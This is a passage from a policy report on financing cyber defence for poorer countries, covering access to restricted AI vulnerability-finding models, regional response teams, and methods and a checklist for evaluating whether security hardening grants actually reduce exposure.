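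Albania suffered a similar shock in July 2022, when hackers working for Iran disrupted its online public services. As a NATO member, it had powerful allies. American investigators and Microsoft helped it respond, a US military team searched its networks for intruders, and tens of millions of dollars in aid followed.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pandemic Fund, pledges to July 2025 | About $3 billion |
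| CEPI, new money sought for 2027 to 2031 | $2.5 billion |
| Cyber aid to Ukraine through the Tallinn Mechanism, a group of donor countries, in its first year | About €200 million |
| US cyber aid to Costa Rica after the 2022 attacks | $25 million |

The Costa Rican package was larger than the average Pandemic Fund grant of $19 million per project, so donors can raise similar sums for a single country. They have mostly done so for allies and after the damage was done. A poor country that has little strategic importance and has not yet suffered a widely publicized attack has a weak claim on this money, even if $2 million would prevent such an attack.

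American support has also shrunk here. In early 2025 the government froze most foreign aid and then dismantled its development agency, USAID, which had paid for cyber defence in Ukraine and elsewhere. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. Other members can keep the forum running, but countries that seek help through it will lose the largest potential donor.

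### Who gets defensive AI

Poorer countries complain that they face new attacks first and receive the tools to stop them last. There is some evidence that they do face attacks first. In 2024 the security company Performanta reported that ransomware gangs were testing their methods on organisations in Africa, Asia and South America before using them in richer countries.

It is hard to measure how much of AI companies' support reaches countries that cannot pay. All eleven launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were American. Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June, and OpenAI's $1 billion in credits may reach few people outside rich countries. Users outside the United States also depend on the US government for access, as the export-control order against two of Anthropic's models showed.

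Countries can get much of the benefit of these models without having access to them. When a model helps someone repair OpenSSL, a hospital in Malawi can download the same patch as one in Boston, though it may lack a technician to install it. Access matters most for software that only one country uses, such as its tax system or patient register, because no foreign company has a reason to examine it.

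The reply to this complaint is that wider access also helps attackers. Anyone who steals a ministry's password could use the model to find flaws, and a poorly protected ministry is more likely to have its password stolen. That is a good reason to limit who holds an account, but a weaker reason to leave whole countries without help. If rivals match these models as soon as Anthropic expects, defenders who are denied access until then will have no time to prepare before attackers have similar tools.

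A regional response team could avoid much of this problem. Governments would send it their code, a few vetted engineers would run the restricted model, and the team would return tested repairs. If ten engineers earning $100,000 a year served 20 countries, their salaries would come to $50,000 per country. Developers could add model credits at little cost. The governments would have to trust the team with knowledge of their unrepaired flaws, so they should choose its staff and decide where it keeps the data.

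The larger proposals have broader aims. In February 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build AI skills, data and computing power. African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for the continent in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates later promised $1 billion for AI projects there. A country could receive money from all three and still lack access to a restricted defensive model, because the model's developer decides who may use it. Donors who want the money to strengthen defences should negotiate access with developers before paying for computing power.

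## Checking whether the money made anything safer

A regional response team could get all its money on time and repair every flaw it found, yet leave its 20 member countries as exposed as before if no ministry installed the repairs. Anyone judging a hardening programme therefore has to follow it through six stages, illustrated here with an invented programme that pays three engineers to repair shared libraries.

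| Stage | Evidence to ask for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | A signed agreement with payment dates | $1 million |
| Paid | The recipient's accounts | $600,000 |
| Work done | Reports, audits, hours worked | 150 flaws reported |
| Weakness removed | A repeat test on the released version | 100 flaws fixed |
| Protection in use | A scan or sample of users' machines | 70% of affected machines updated after 90 days |
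| Still there two years later | The same tests again | Fixes intact, but two engineers gone |

Most programmes report only the first three stages, because the funder knows what it pledged and paid and the recipient knows what work it did. The later stages happen on other people's computers, often after the final report is due, and open-source projects rarely know who runs their code. Reporting a disappointing result could also endanger the recipient's next grant.

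Even basic funding records can be missing. In *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source*, Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues (2024) found that the EU's Next Generation Internet programme kept no register of the amount, date and purpose of each project's funding. Intermediaries distribute the money, and privacy law makes it harder to publish details of grants to individuals. Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, some of whom evaluate such programmes for a living, warn that checking a project against its agreed milestones may measure compliance rather than impact.

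The 800 tickets reported for the Jenkins grant show that work was done, but not that Jenkins became safer. More usefully, Alpha-Omega also reports that only five of the project's acceptance tests still failed with the stricter security setting on. But that doesn't show how many users have turned the setting on.

Akrites has promised to count patches installed instead of patches published. In the Linux Foundation's launch announcement, Pat Opet, security chief at JPMorganChase, argues for this on the grounds that AI has cut the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it to almost nothing, so the time between a fix and its installation has to shrink too. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws that CISA listed as under attack.

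A bank can count its own updated machines, but a fund for shared software has to estimate how many machines have been updated. Package registries record how often people download each version, and researchers can scan internet-facing machines. Neither method covers a hospital's internal network, so the funder also has to survey a sample of operators.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose that similar libraries without a grant fixed 60 of every 100 comparable flaws over the same period. The programme then produced 40 additional fixes, not 100, and each cost $15,000 instead of $6,000. If the 60 is a rough estimate and the true number could be anywhere from 50 to 70, each additional fix cost between $12,000 and $20,000.

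The programme may still have brought the other 60 fixes forward. If it did so by three months on average, and each of the 40 extra fixes gives two years of protection, the total is 60 × 3 + 40 × 24 = 1,140 months. Crediting the programme with two years of protection for each of the 100 fixes would give 2,400 months.

A funder can choose a comparison group of unfunded projects with similar users, code and staff before the work starts, but a fair match is hard to find. Projects that apply for security grants probably care more about security than projects that don't, so the comparison may make the programme look more effective than it is.

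A staggered roll-out avoids this problem if the order is random. After the Heartbleed flaw was disclosed in 2014, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found operators whose servers were still vulnerable and randomly divided them into two groups, emailing one at once and the other later. They measured patching directly, by scanning the servers again. Before the second group got its emails, 39.5 per cent of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8 per cent of the second. The emails increased patching, but about two-thirds of the patching in the first group would have happened without them.

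Funders that score applications can compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, since the two groups should be similar. The economist Sabrina Howell used this method in 2017 on energy companies that had applied for US government research grants. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10 to 19 per cent. The method measures a grant's effect on borderline applicants, who may differ from the strongest ones. It works only if the funder keeps rejected applicants' scores.

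Successful attacks are usually too rare for a small programme to measure its effect on them. If 2 per cent of towns suffer a serious attack each year and a grant halves the risk, a one-year study would need about 2,300 towns with the grant and 2,300 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A study of Tennessee's 208 organisations would have been too small to detect it reliably. Smaller programmes are better off measuring something common, such as the share of machines missing an important patch.

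### Studies of paid open-source work

Osborne and colleagues found no randomised trials of open-source funding, and most of the research they reviewed reported only correlations. *O$$ Security* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, is typical. It examined the 1,000 most downloaded packages for the programming languages Python and JavaScript. Funded packages scored moderately better on an automated check of security practices, and those with more funding sources tended to score better too.

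The study's answer to whether more money brings better security is "kind of". It used data from a single point in time, so it can't show whether money improved security or well-run projects attracted money. It recorded whether a package had certain kinds of funding, but not how much. One of the funders, Tidelift, pays maintainers partly to adopt security practices.

There is better evidence on how money changes developers' behaviour, though mostly for small gifts. GitHub Sponsors lets people support developers with monthly payments, such as $5 or $50. By March 2026, 49,148 users could receive these payments, according to *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026). *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared developers who signed up with a random sample of users who had not. After the scheme launched in 2019, those who signed up increased their new projects,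 issue reports and code changes by more than 50 per cent. Once they received money, they started fewer projects and did less community work, but wrote code as often as before. The amount they received made no detectable difference.

Medappa, Tunc and Li (2023), in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, found that sponsorship increased maintenance and left the creation of new software largely unchanged. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found only a short-lived rise in code changes, followed by a slight dampening effect. On balance, small payments seem to support maintenance better than the creation of new software, which suits hardening. But these studies measured activity rather than security, and the effects of small monthly payments don't reliably predict those of a salary.

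Paying one group can also change what another group does for free. In November 2013 the Internet Bug Bounty began paying outsiders who found security flaws in Python. Python's own maintainers did not claim the rewards. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) matched 75 of them with 75 Java maintainers, whose project had no such bounty, and followed both groups until the end of 2019. Relative to the Java group, the Python maintainers filed 48 per cent fewer bug reports and 38 per cent fewer suggestions for improvements.

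The bounty still seems to have helped security, since bugs became harder to find. Zhou and colleagues think the maintainers had fewer ideas for improvements because they learned less from hunting bugs. The researchers got similar results when they compared the maintainers with people who maintain other Python libraries, so a peculiarity of Java probably doesn't explain the findings. A funder who counted only the outsiders' reports would have missed the drop in the maintainers' ideas.

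Fixes also differ in how many people they protect. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) estimates how better or worse upkeep of one package would affect the packages that depend on it. Roughly 720 of 718,750 Python packages (about 0.1 per cent) accounted for 80 per cent of the total effect. Existing support schemes varied widely in how well they targeted those packages. The model measures upkeep by recent activity, so it can underrate a finished library that rarely needs changes. It is still useful for checking whether a programme's fixes went to packages whose upkeep strongly affects others.

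### Audits and preparedness scores

At a hearing in April 2025, the chairman of a House subcommittee said that the federal cyber grants had "undoubtedly improved" state and local security, based on what stakeholders had told the committee (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Cybersecurity Is Local, Too*, 2025). Many of those stakeholders had received the money or hoped to. The chairman also said that Congress had a duty to evaluate the programme.

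GAO reported that month that the programme had provided about $172 million for 839 projects by August 2024. It checked how the Department of Homeland Security ran the grants and what the projects were for, but did not estimate how many attacks the projects had prevented. GAO had criticised FEMA's older preparedness grants more sharply, finding that after a decade and more than $35 billion of spending, FEMA still lacked clear measures of what states could do and what gaps remained.

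The evaluation CISA proposed in June 2026 won't show whether the grants made anything safer. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes interviews with federal staff, perhaps a focus group, and a one-hour survey of the 55 states and territories that received grants. The state officials who answer the survey lead the committees that planned the spending. CISA will not survey towns separately or compare those that got help with those that didn't. It hopes to use the answers as a baseline for later studies, although most of the grants will already have gone out.

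The evaluation would cost the government about $348,000, or 0.03 per cent of the $1 billion programme. For somewhat more, CISA could compare unpatched machines in towns that joined in the first round with those in towns that joined in the third. It still has time to do this, because recipients have until fiscal 2029 to finish their projects.

Covid-19 tested whether preparedness scores predict how well countries fare in a pandemic. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first of 195 countries, and more than a million Americans then died of Covid-19. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022, *The Lancet*) found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates in 177 countries. Trust in government and in other people was a better predictor of low infection rates.

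Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had helped create the index, disagreed. They adjusted for age and counted excess deaths, which include those that governments failed to record as Covid, and found that countries with higher scores did better, with the United States as a striking exception. Counting excess deaths is fairer to countries with good laboratories than counting reported ones, but the *Lancet* study had also corrected for under-reporting, so poor records do not explain the whole disagreement. A funder can reasonably use the scores to identify countries that lack laboratories, but a higher score does not prove that fewer people will die.

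### When one payer replaces another

Suppose three companies each give a library $100,000 a year. The government then taxes each company $40,000 and gives the $120,000 to the library. If the companies care only about the library's total income, each will cut its gift to $60,000 and the library will still get $300,000. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved this neutrality result in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). It holds when the people who pay the tax were already giving at least as much as they are taxed. Taxing people who don't already give would increase the library's income, because they have no gifts to cut.

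In practice, public money usually displaces only part of private funding. A 2017 meta-analysis by De Wit and Bekkers found that an extra dollar of government support reduced private giving by 64 cents in experiments, but was associated with a 6-cent increase in data from outside the laboratory. Andreoni and Payne (2011) found a larger reduction, about 75 cents, among more than 8,000 American charities, mostly because charities that won grants did less fundraising. An open-source foundation that wins a public grant should therefore keep asking companies for money.

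Donor money can also displace government spending. Lu and colleagues (2010) estimated that each dollar of health aid to governments in poorer countries led them to cut their own health spending by 43 cents to $1.14. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) found that this result depended heavily on a few unusual or unreliable figures, so the size of the effect is still disputed.

If a foundation offered to pay every county's MS-ISAC fee, it would mostly replace public money in the third of states that were preparing to join. In the other states it would buy new protection, at least until legislators decided to rely on the foundation permanently. The foundation could limit this displacement of public money by requiring each state to maintain its own cyber spending and by announcing in advance when its share will fall. Such terms can backfire in poor counties that have no spending to maintain, so the foundation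 should exempt those counties.

### Warning signs

A funder should be wary of credits quoted as dollars, positions without a successor, and a rising count of flaws found. A new announcement can also include money that was announced before, so it helps to ask which payments are new.

### Checklist for a hardening programme

Before the first payment:

1. List cash, credits and staff time separately, and leave out anything the funder has announced before.
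2. Measure the weakness now, using a test that someone can repeat.
3. Choose a comparison group, or let chance decide who starts first. Keep the scores of rejected applicants.
4. Record what the recipient, other donors and the government already spend.
5. Set aside money for the check. A $50,000 study makes no sense for one $10,000 grant, but can cover a hundred of them.
6. Write down which result would lead the funder to stop or change the programme.

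While the work is under way:

7. Count a flaw as fixed only when someone other than its finder has confirmed it and tested the released repair.
8. Measure the share of affected machines with the fix after 30 and 90 days.
9. Ask whether unpaid maintainers are doing more, less or different work.

At the end, and again two years later:

10. Subtract what the comparison group achieved, and give a range instead of a single figure.
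11. Check whether other payers have cut their contributions.
12. Repeat the first test, and find out who now does the work and who pays them.
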